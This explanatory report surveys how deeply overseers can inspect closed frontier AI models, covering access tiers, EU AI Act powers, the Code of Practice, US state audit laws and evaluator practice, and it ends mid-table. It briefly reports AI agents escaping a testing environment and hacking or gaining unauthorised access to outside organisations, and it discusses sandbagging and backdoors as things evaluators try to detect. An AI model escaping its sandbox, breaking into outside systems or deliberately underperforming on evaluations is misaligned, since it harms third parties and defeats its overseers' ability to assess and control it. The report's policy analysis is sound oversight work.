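# How deeply overseers should be able to inspect AI models, and whether access should rise with deployment risk

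## What overseers can be given access to

Companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, usually keep them closed. The model stays on the company's servers, and customers send it text and get text back through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Overseers, meaning anyone outside the company who checks its models, usually start with the same access. A company can also show them some of the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, let them train the model further on their own data, let them examine and alter all of its internals, or give them records of how it built and tested the model. Each kind of access helps overseers learn more about what the model can do, but it also exposes more of the company's most valuable and most dangerous property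 to leaks. The policy question is whether the law should require deeper access as the stakes of a deployment rise.

The question of how much access to give overseers concerns closed models. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), anyone with enough hardware can already inspect and alter the model, but they can't read the developer's internal files.

### One prompt, from end to end

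When an overseer asks a language model for help with something dangerous, software first splits the request into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which might become "com", "put" and "ation". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's output and adds information to each token's numbers from the tokens around it (*Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, 2025). By the later layers, the numbers for "bank" can differ depending on whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. These intermediate values are the model's activations, and they are specific to the input it is processing.

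From the last layer's activations the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the system draws the next token from them, a sequence that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out in full. If token *i* has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

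where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, sets how much randomness the system allows. As T approaches zero the highest-scoring token always wins. The system adds the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one, until the answer is complete.

Suppose a model can start its response with only three tokens, which begin a refusal, a question back to the user and a compliant answer, and have logits of 3, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. If an overseer sees only text and sends the prompt ten times, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the compliant opening never appears. With access to the probabilities, the overseer can see the 4% in a single query. That figure covers only the first token, and the model might still change course a sentence later. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI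 Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the gains from deeper access, since evaluators can estimate how a model's performance is distributed without repeated sampling.

With black-box access, the overseer sees only the prompt and the output text. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal computation, such as the logits or the activations at selected layers. White-box access lets the overseer see all of that computation and change it while the model runs.

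Permission to look at a model's activations is separate from permission to change them, and Bucknall and Trager list the two separately. An overseer can set part of a layer to zero and watch how the output changes (ablation) without knowing what values it erased. An overseer can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations, without being able to alter them. Experimenters can also interfere with a model by using a steering vector, a learned set of numbers added to the activations during a run to strengthen or weaken some behaviour. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares steering with two more familiar methods, prompting, which changes the input, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Steering changes the activations and leaves the weights as they were.

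### What stands behind the prompt

Activations change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again. During training the model makes a prediction, a formula called the loss function measures how bad the prediction was, and the software computes a gradient: for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

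w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η the size of the step. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model with new data. An overseer might fine-tune a model to find out whether a little extra training brings back an ability that the developer had tried to suppress. Gradients serve testers in another way too. An overseer who can compute how a small change to the input would affect the chance of a harmful answer can search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, with far less trial and error.

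Companies also hold several versions of a model, and an overseer's findings depend on which one it receives. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training, let an overseer trace when an ability appeared. A "helpful-only" version has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so an overseer can use it to test whether the model is able to do a task that it would otherwise refuse.

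The released product usually also has safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs. Someone testing the product from outside may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. This is why people distinguish between a model, which is the trained network itself, and a system, which is the model together with its filters, tools and interface.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Companies may withhold this text or show only a summary. Charnock and colleagues value the raw version because it can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused or didn't fully try.

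### Where the tiers came from

The idea that a company might permit some operations on a model and block others began as advice about releasing products. AI researchers had mostly debated whether to post a model's code and weights for anyone to download. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observed that a trained model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use without holding the file. Shevlane saw no level of disclosure that would let recipients do only beneficial things, and a developer could never take back the information it disclosed. If the developer instead kept the model on a server and let people use it there, it could set rules about who used the model and for what, and put up barriers against modifying or reproducing it. Shevlane called this arrangement structured access. OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API, was an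 early example. The arrangement was chiefly for customers, and the paper touched on oversight only briefly, suggesting that developers let academics run tests of a model's inner workings without handing over the model.

Bucknall and Trager asked what access outside researchers needed. They sorted access into five groups: sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying, and supporting material such as training data and checkpoints. They recorded which kinds 66 safety papers had used and interviewed 12 researchers. Studies that measured a model's behaviour could mostly manage with sampling, while interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its behaviour, often had to read and change internals. Seven interviewees, all based mainly in universities, reported that the available access determined which projects they pursued. The count of papers therefore probably understates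 what researchers would have done with more access, since it covers only work that was possible under the limits of the time.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access that auditors can have. It takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box from security and software testing and adds outside-the-box access, which covers material surrounding a model, such as source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. The paper also describes "de facto white-box access", which lets an auditor run any procedure on the model's internals but not copy its weights. An auditor can therefore inspect a model deeply without possessing it, and much of the argument about security is over how well engineers can allow such inspection while preventing copying.

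### Where the lines fall

In ordinary use, black-box access is permission to send a model inputs and see its outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited internals or controls, such as token probabilities, selected activations, or fine-tuning through an interface. White-box access is the full ability to inspect and alter the internals, with or without a copy of the weights. Company information is non-public material about how a developer built, tested and used the model. It covers everything Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box, as well as how the firm is run. The inventory in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes board minutes, records of computing use, approval emails and interviews with staff.

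Authors agree on the outline of the access tiers but not on the details. For example, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which adapts the scheme of Charnock and colleagues but puts some items in a different tier.

| What the overseer gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
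|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Raw chain of thought | Not placed | Black-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Helpful-only version | Not placed | Black-box | Outside-the-box | Not placed |
| Fine-tuning on own data | White-box | Grey-box | Outside-the-box | Grey-box |
| Full training data | Outside-the-box | On a separate scale for information | Outside-the-box | White-box |

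The classification of fine-tuning varies the most. An overseer who uploads examples through an API and then queries the retrained model has changed the weights without seeing them. The overseer's view of the model is close to black-box access, even though the ability to change it is close to white-box. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on custom data in the grey tier and fine-tuning with a loss function the evaluator designs in the white tier.

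Other fields use these terms even more loosely. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), grey-box access may mean no more than seeing the probability of an output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers how to investigate incidents after the fact, uses it to mean having a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but none of the model's internals. It calls the three labels a coarse shorthand. A statute that required "grey-box access" without defining it would leave developers and overseers to argue over what it meant, so a workable rule has to list the operations it permits. No agreed list exists. According to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, the field still lacks a shared operational definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards.

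### Who the overseers are

Overseers differ in what they can demand and in what they do. A regulator can compel a company as far as statute allows. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models; the British institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, and the American one set up voluntary testing agreements with developers. Independent evaluators are private organisations with different specialities. Hurel and colleagues name METR, which measures how well models carry out substantial general tasks; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend; and Irregular, which concentrates on cybersecurity. A hired auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard and gives an opinion that outsiders can rely on.

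An overseer with legal authority does not necessarily have deep access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an imagined incident in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document store, malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, an update to the model or a weak check on the payment tool. In their example, the company that made the model can search its weights and training data, and the advice firm can search its own logs. The regulator has only the harmful outputs and must infer the cause from those, with less confidence. The type of overseer also matters to the security argument, because Hurel and colleagues rate the dangers of giving access to private evaluators and independent researchers but do not cover government regulators.

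### What "deployment risk" can mean

Deployment risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from using a model inside or outside the company. A law that based overseers' access on this risk would need a way to measure it, and there are several possible ways.

Charnock and colleagues rely mainly on capability as the measure of risk. Querying might be enough for a minor update to an existing model, while a step-change in capabilities might call for white-box access. Risk also depends on use, since the same model can write advertising copy or help to triage patients. The EU's AI Act accordingly has one set of duties for systems in high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A regulator could also count users. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, proposes that governments could require outside study of models deployed at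 scale. Another measure is autonomy, which depends on the tools and permissions a model receives. A model that can run code or move money can do harm without a person carrying out its advice. Risk can also come from internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work before or without any release. Brundage and colleagues stress that harm can arise from a model that never reaches a customer.

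Different measures of deployment risk can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose a company has an older model that answers medical questions for a hundred million people, and a new one that only its own engineers use, with permission to write and run code on the company's servers. The older model ranks far higher by use and number of users. But the new one may be the company's most capable and most autonomous system, and a rule triggered by public release would not cover it. The choice of measure therefore determines both when an overseer first gets access and how deep that access goes.

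### Four positions

One view is that overseers should get more access as risk rises, from querying models in routine releases to fully inspecting them in the most consequential ones. Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme of this kind.

Others want deep access to every frontier model, partly because a shallow test may be why a dangerous model was classed as safe. *Model access for third-parties* describes a related "model access gap" between what a laboratory's employees and outsiders can do with a model, and argues for closing it.

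A more cautious position is that deep access should be rare because every extra person or interface with access to the weights is another way they could leak. This fits the modest role that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives outside assessment, which is to confirm, independently test and supplement the developer's own evaluations. Some of that work requires only querying the model.

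The remaining position is that overseers should have access to the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors who examine a model in isolation will misjudge its risk, which also depends on how the company guards its systems, uses its models internally and makes decisions about safety. This position is compatible with any of the others, since a law could deny nearly everyone access to the weights and still let overseers see the company's records.

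## What the law requires and what evaluators get today

European law already lets a regulator demand nearly every kind of access described above, including the weights and whatever tools a company's own staff use. But it doesn't specify how much access each level of risk calls for. American states have so far asked mostly for documents and audits. Independent evaluators rely largely on what companies agree to give them, which has often been a few days with a model they can only query.

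### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the makers of general-purpose models under the supervision of the European Commission, through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to makers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. A company that breaks the rules now risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

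The Commission can begin with documents. Under the European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), it may ask for the records that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. It doesn't have to show first that a model is dangerous. A provider that sends an incomplete or misleading answer can face a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

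The European Commission's *Article 92* covers access to the model itself and gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The office may check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks across the EU, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The words "in particular" mean that the office can act without an alert, although Lawfare describes the second ground as though one were required.

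The range of access is the same on either ground. Article 92 mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and leaves the details to later rules. Those rules came in July 2026 with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They let the Commission ask for source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and its requests aren't limited to that. Each decision must specify the components, conditions and deadline, and can set minimum connection speeds. A slow interface could stop an evaluator from finishing the thousands of automated tests it may need to run.

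The Commission's requests must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the regulation ties the depth of access to the question the Commission is trying to answer, which isn't the same as tying it to risk. An official who wants to know whether a model will help someone culture a pathogen might learn a good deal by querying a version that doesn't refuse requests. The same official might need code and internal records to check a company's account of its training data, even if the model were fairly harmless.

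The Commission may require a provider to switch off logging of what evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and train its next model to pass them. But Charnock and colleagues list audit trails, which record who connected and what they did, among the safeguards that make deeper access tolerable. If the provider keeps no log, someone else has to be able to detect misuse by the evaluators.

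The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced testers of frontier models gained that experience by working with the developers, so the Commission would have to weigh their contracts, though a contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. It must also assess experts' information security before appointing them, and the provider may object to the choice in writing.

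In urgent cases, the Commission may keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence must at first sight show an infringement.

Under a separate part of the Act, national authorities supervise AI systems in high-risk uses. Article 74(13) lets them see a system's source code only when other checks are exhausted or have proved insufficient. Deeper access therefore depends on whether lighter methods have failed, and two high-risk systems with very different stakes would go through the same steps.

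### How the Commission has used its powers

During the year before August 2026, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Formal enforcement then began with requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by late August more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in an October speech that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) covers the speech and the two cases that have since drawn the most attention.

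In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to a Euronews report that Constantin cites, the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. On that account, the Commission has used its power to request information from the two companies but has not yet demanded to test their models.

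Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research activities, and both break-ins happened during testing. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The dispute matters for any rule that would give overseers deeper access as deployment risk rises. If the exemption covers a developer's own testing, the Commission's strongest powers might not apply until after testing, the stage at which these two models did their damage.

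The AI Office may also have too few staff to use its powers fully. Pisonero Hernández says in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Virkkunen announced in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU plans to expand its capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, and aims to have this working by 2027. Until then, a white-box evaluation by the Commission would probably depend heavily on the experts it appoints.

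### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

Article 92 gives private evaluators no right of their own to access models. Their best claim to access comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The drafters assumed this would cover about five to 15 companies, but warned that the computing threshold could soon include hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier.

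The main commitment, in Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to their own testing. Evaluators must get "adequate" access, on the terms that Appendix 3.4 sets for a company's internal teams. Those terms include, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, but they do not name the weights. Evaluators should also get relevant training data, earlier test results and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user's first message). The company must also provide enough computing power and engineering help.

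The appendix also treats time as a resource. Evaluators need enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. A company could therefore defend a shorter period for a simple test, but it would have to explain why that test was an exception.

The depth of access depends on what counts as "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A provider can follow best practice (the methods that providers accept as the best available at the time), meet the state of the art (the forefront of research, governance and technology), or use something even more innovative. The best-practice standard is partly circular, because it rests on what providers accept. If they all decided that querying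 a model was enough, an evaluator would struggle to argue that best practice required more.

Two of the Code's recitals, the statements of principle at its start, support deeper inspection when risks are high. Under one, appropriate measures must often be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Under the other, scrutiny must be proportionate to the risk. Neither specifies which operations an evaluator should be able to perform at each level of risk. Charnock and colleagues have proposed filling that gap by matching a level of access to each of the three standards.

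Appendix 3.2 links access to risk more concretely. It covers elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being studied. They must also try to prevent sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. If a plausible attacker could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, a test that relied on prompts alone would not meet the Code's requirement. Evaluators could use this clause to argue for deeper access on the basis of a particular threat, which is easier to debate than a general risk score.

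#### Exceptions and security limits

A company can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must have been on the market before the Code or have passed a full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm and have no other reason to think it more dangerous.

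This exception saves time when a developer releases a small update, but it also means the developer's own light tests can determine whether an outsider examines the model before release. If those tests underestimate what the model can do, it may be released without the examination that would have revealed the mistake. Under the Code, companies should allow a safety margin wide enough for measurement errors, but each company decides how wide that is. The risk of missing such mistakes motivates the case for deep access to every frontier model.

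A signatory may also go without outside evaluators if it searches early and can't find qualified ones. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Security requirements also limit access. Companies must consider how deeper access could affect the security of the weights, limit how many people can reach them through less protected interfaces, and run background checks on contractors who might reasonably gain access to unreleased weights. Evaluators must also maintain adequate security. Under the Code, each company decides how to balance these duties against its duty to give adequate access, so two signatories could reach quite different arrangements and both claim to comply.

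#### Before release, after release and inside the company

The Code's terms change once a model is on the market. Under Measure 3.5, independent evaluators should get free access to the most capable released version, its chain of thought where one exists, and the version with the fewest safety measures. The terms no longer include activations and gradients, but they give evaluators more freedom to publish. Except in unusual cases, a company can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days, and it promises not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Appendix 3.5 contains no similar promise about publishing pre-release test results.

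Models that a company uses only internally receive less outside attention. The Code requires the full assessment, including external evaluators, at least before a model goes on the market. Before then, the company runs lighter evaluations that don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3, and does more if the results warrant it. So although the Code covers internal models, one could run for months with only the company evaluating it.

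### What American states require

The state laws give outsiders more access to company disclosures than to models for testing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. The disclosures could show an official that a company's account of its testing is thin, but they are not a substitute for rerunning the tests. The report, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. It also credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois.

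Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, signed in July 2026, also requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year, starting in 2028. The law covers access to the audit results, how long companies keep them and what they publish, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, update it each year and issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model. They would have one audit a year whether they made a leap in capability or only minor releases.

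Other new laws deal with who may act as an auditor. California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to draft standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose members advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures, compares the future auditors to the accounting firms that check company finances. It argues that AI auditors need access to a developer's internal systems. Licensing settles whether an auditor is competent and independent, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether "internal systems" includes the model's activations or only the company's files.

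The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and company plans, and cautions that evaluations that measure what assessors want to know remain very hard to build. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for legislation that would provide for outside testing and put evaluators inside the laboratories. An evaluator inside a company could follow a model through development and internal use, whereas one who arrives for a test before release sees a single version for a limited time. How much an embedded evaluator could learn would depend on which systems and meetings the law opened to them.

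The main rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Who gets access | To what | What triggers it | Does depth rise with risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | European Commission | Documents and other information | A request from the Commission | No set scale |
| AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office or appointed experts | Anything from an API to weights and employee-level access | Insufficient information, or an inquiry into systemic risk | Depth follows the aim of the evaluation |
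| AI Act, Article 74(13) | National authorities | Source code of a high-risk system | Other checks exhausted or insufficient | Depth follows the failure of lighter checks |
| Code of Practice, before release | Independent evaluators | Queries, and internals "as appropriate" | Release of a model with systemic risk, with exceptions | In principle, without fixed levels |
| Code of Practice, after release | Independent evaluators | Released and least restricted versions, with chains of thought | A model on the market, with exceptions | No set scale |
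| California SB 53 | State bodies and the public | Company disclosures | Duties on frontier developers | No set scale for access |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors | Material for a yearly audit | The calendar, from 2028 | The audit is yearly whatever the risk |

### What evaluators have received

Evaluators have received much less than the Code lists. Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluations and found that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought. Companies also gave them limited technical information, which they often could not verify. Conditions varied between evaluations, and evaluators usually had days rather than weeks to work.

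Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, is the clearest case. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate it. That is at most five working days, a quarter of the 20 that the Code gives as an example. The Code was already public, but the Commission could not yet enforce the duties behind it. A leading developer's practice was therefore far from the Code's ordinary case, though this does not prove that Anthropic broke a commitment, since the 20 days are only an example and some tests need less time.

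A short calculation helps to explain why a week may be too little. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on a proportion p of its attempts, and an evaluator wants to estimate that proportion to within a margin d, with 95% confidence. The number of independent attempts needed is roughly

n ≈ 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

If the model succeeds one time in 20 and the evaluator wants a margin of two percentage points, the evaluator needs about 456 attempts. If each attempt takes two hours, as a long task for an AI agent might, and ten can run at once, the attempts take nearly four days of continuous running. That covers one task in one configuration, and it doesn't include time to fix faults in the test, try a better prompt or read the transcripts to see why the model failed. More computing power would shorten the wait, which is one reason the Code treats it as part of access.

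Some evaluators get no access before release. They have to test the commercial product, where safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do and request limits can leave too few results for a firm conclusion. Customers are already using the model by then, so a warning comes too late to affect the decision to release it. At the other end of the range Charnock and colleagues describe, an assessment can last more than 20 business days. Longer assessments take up the developer's staff time and may delay a launch, so a company under competitive pressure has a reason to keep them short even when it trusts the evaluator.

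Evaluators' access shows signs of improving. In some 2025 evaluations, testers could read the chain of thought and had more time to work. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic drew on internal company evidence as well as the models. Anthropic also voluntarily offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández. He also reports Virkkunen's reminder that access would become mandatory, where necessary, from August 2026.

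The Code is also used to assess practice outside Europe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares its clauses on evaluators with practice for the leading models of eight companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China. The regulator can make such comparisons more easily than the public, because signatories must tell the AI Office what access and resources their internal and external evaluators had, or arrange for the external ones to report it directly. They publish only summaries of these reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Anyone else who wants to know whether an evaluator had five days or 20, or saw any activations, depends on what the company and the evaluator choose to disclose.

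## The case for access that rises with risk

The argument for scaling access with risk begins with the shortage of people who can evaluate a frontier model well. A deep evaluation takes up a lot of their time. Misjudging a minor update will usually do less harm than misjudging the first model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the law demanded the deepest inspection of every release, evaluators would spend much of their time on releases where mistakes would do the least harm.

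Suppose evaluators can offer 60 weeks of work in total, and developers plan six releases. An equal split gives each release ten weeks. If five are small updates that need four weeks each, the evaluators can spend 40 weeks on the sixth, which may be long enough to build new tests for it.

### Few evaluators and costly work

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

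Deeper access requires more auditors, with a wider range of expertise. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since nobody can check work they don't understand. He also says that a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none unless staff are there to explain them. On this view, a law that gave a team of five access to the training records might achieve very little.

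According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), several testers often share one connection to a model and hit its cap on requests before they can finish a thorough evaluation. Tests are also becoming more expensive. The head of one evaluation company told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test, built on serious unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

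Evaluations also burden developers. Their staff have to screen the evaluators, set up restricted accounts and answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the few employees who know how to do this may not have time. Developers may also keep changing the model during a long evaluation, so after 20 business days, the version that the evaluators tested may differ from the one that customers receive.

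For the largest companies, the supply of auditors is probably a tighter limit than money. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the most demanding kinds several million dollars a year. Even at $5 million each, auditing 15 companies would cost $75 million a year. But the field could not supply the most demanding audit to every developer at once, although they think it could probably cover the industry with lighter ones. They also warn that requiring more than good auditors can supply encourages firms to churn out bad audits. A start-up that couldn't manage even a light audit might drop its product.

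Evaluators already decide how much time to spend on a system partly by how dangerous they expect it to be and partly by how much they would learn from testing it. But the access they get doesn't reliably increase with the risk. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers worked in OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved. Supporters of tying access to risk can fairly argue that their rule would have given these investigators more access.

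### Access Levels: what an evaluator receives

Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3) for evaluators who test a model for dangerous capabilities. Each level covers access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Each higher level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; safety classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; choice of sampling method; token probabilities; the classifiers' responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to the classifiers |
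| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; topics with both harmless and harmful uses; the model's specification; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed breakdown of the datasets; methods of selecting and filtering them; safety precautions |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Configuration of connections to tools and data; sampling settings | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent, including filters on outside sources |
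| Company's own tests | Statements about results, including conflicting ones, dangerous tendencies and elicitation methods | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards; design and measured performance of the filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety datasets, including hostile prompts; rules on employees' access |
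| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Release it might suit | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, a release decision that depends on the results, or a case where secure tools can support white-box access |

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network. At AL1, the evaluator can give the helpful-only version hacking tasks and read its chain of thought. If the model fails, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether a little more training would have let it succeed. At AL2, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on worked examples and test it again, using token probabilities to get a firmer estimate from fewer attempts. At AL3, the evaluator can also check the activations for signs that the model is deliberately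 underperforming, and design a training objective to draw out the ability.

Charnock and colleagues present AL1 as the minimum access that the EU's Code of Practice allows for frontier models, but many evaluators receive less. Those who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short of AL1 on time alone. A law based on these levels would therefore raise the minimum as well as the maximum, giving many evaluators more access even to low-risk models.

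They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers now. Companies have already offered parts of it, including token probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data, and OpenAI and Anthropic have shown the British and American government institutes details of their safety classifiers. AL3 is more experimental. Most of the evidence for white-box testing comes from models with public weights, and as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model. Even AL3 doesn't require the company to hand over the weights.

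Charnock and colleagues' general classification counts viewing some activations as grey-box access, but the list for AL2 omits activations, which appear only at AL3. An evaluator who wanted to train a simple probe for deception would therefore have to request the same level of access as one who wanted gradients and a custom loss function. A law that listed the permitted operations would avoid this problem.

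A developer can also combine levels, for instance by offering AL2 access to the model with AL1 information. More of one resource can partly make up for less of another, as when token probabilities save an evaluator time. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, can be very hard to find by querying even if the evaluator has the whole training dataset. Long internal reports are also of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read them.

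### AI Assurance Levels: how far an auditor can vouch for a company

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which first describe how much confidence an audit can justify and then what an auditor would need to reach it. The idea comes from other industries, where a reviewer may give "limited" or "reasonable" assurance depending on how much checking the client pays for and how serious an error would be.

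| Level | Duration | Typical access | Main methods | Recommended developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
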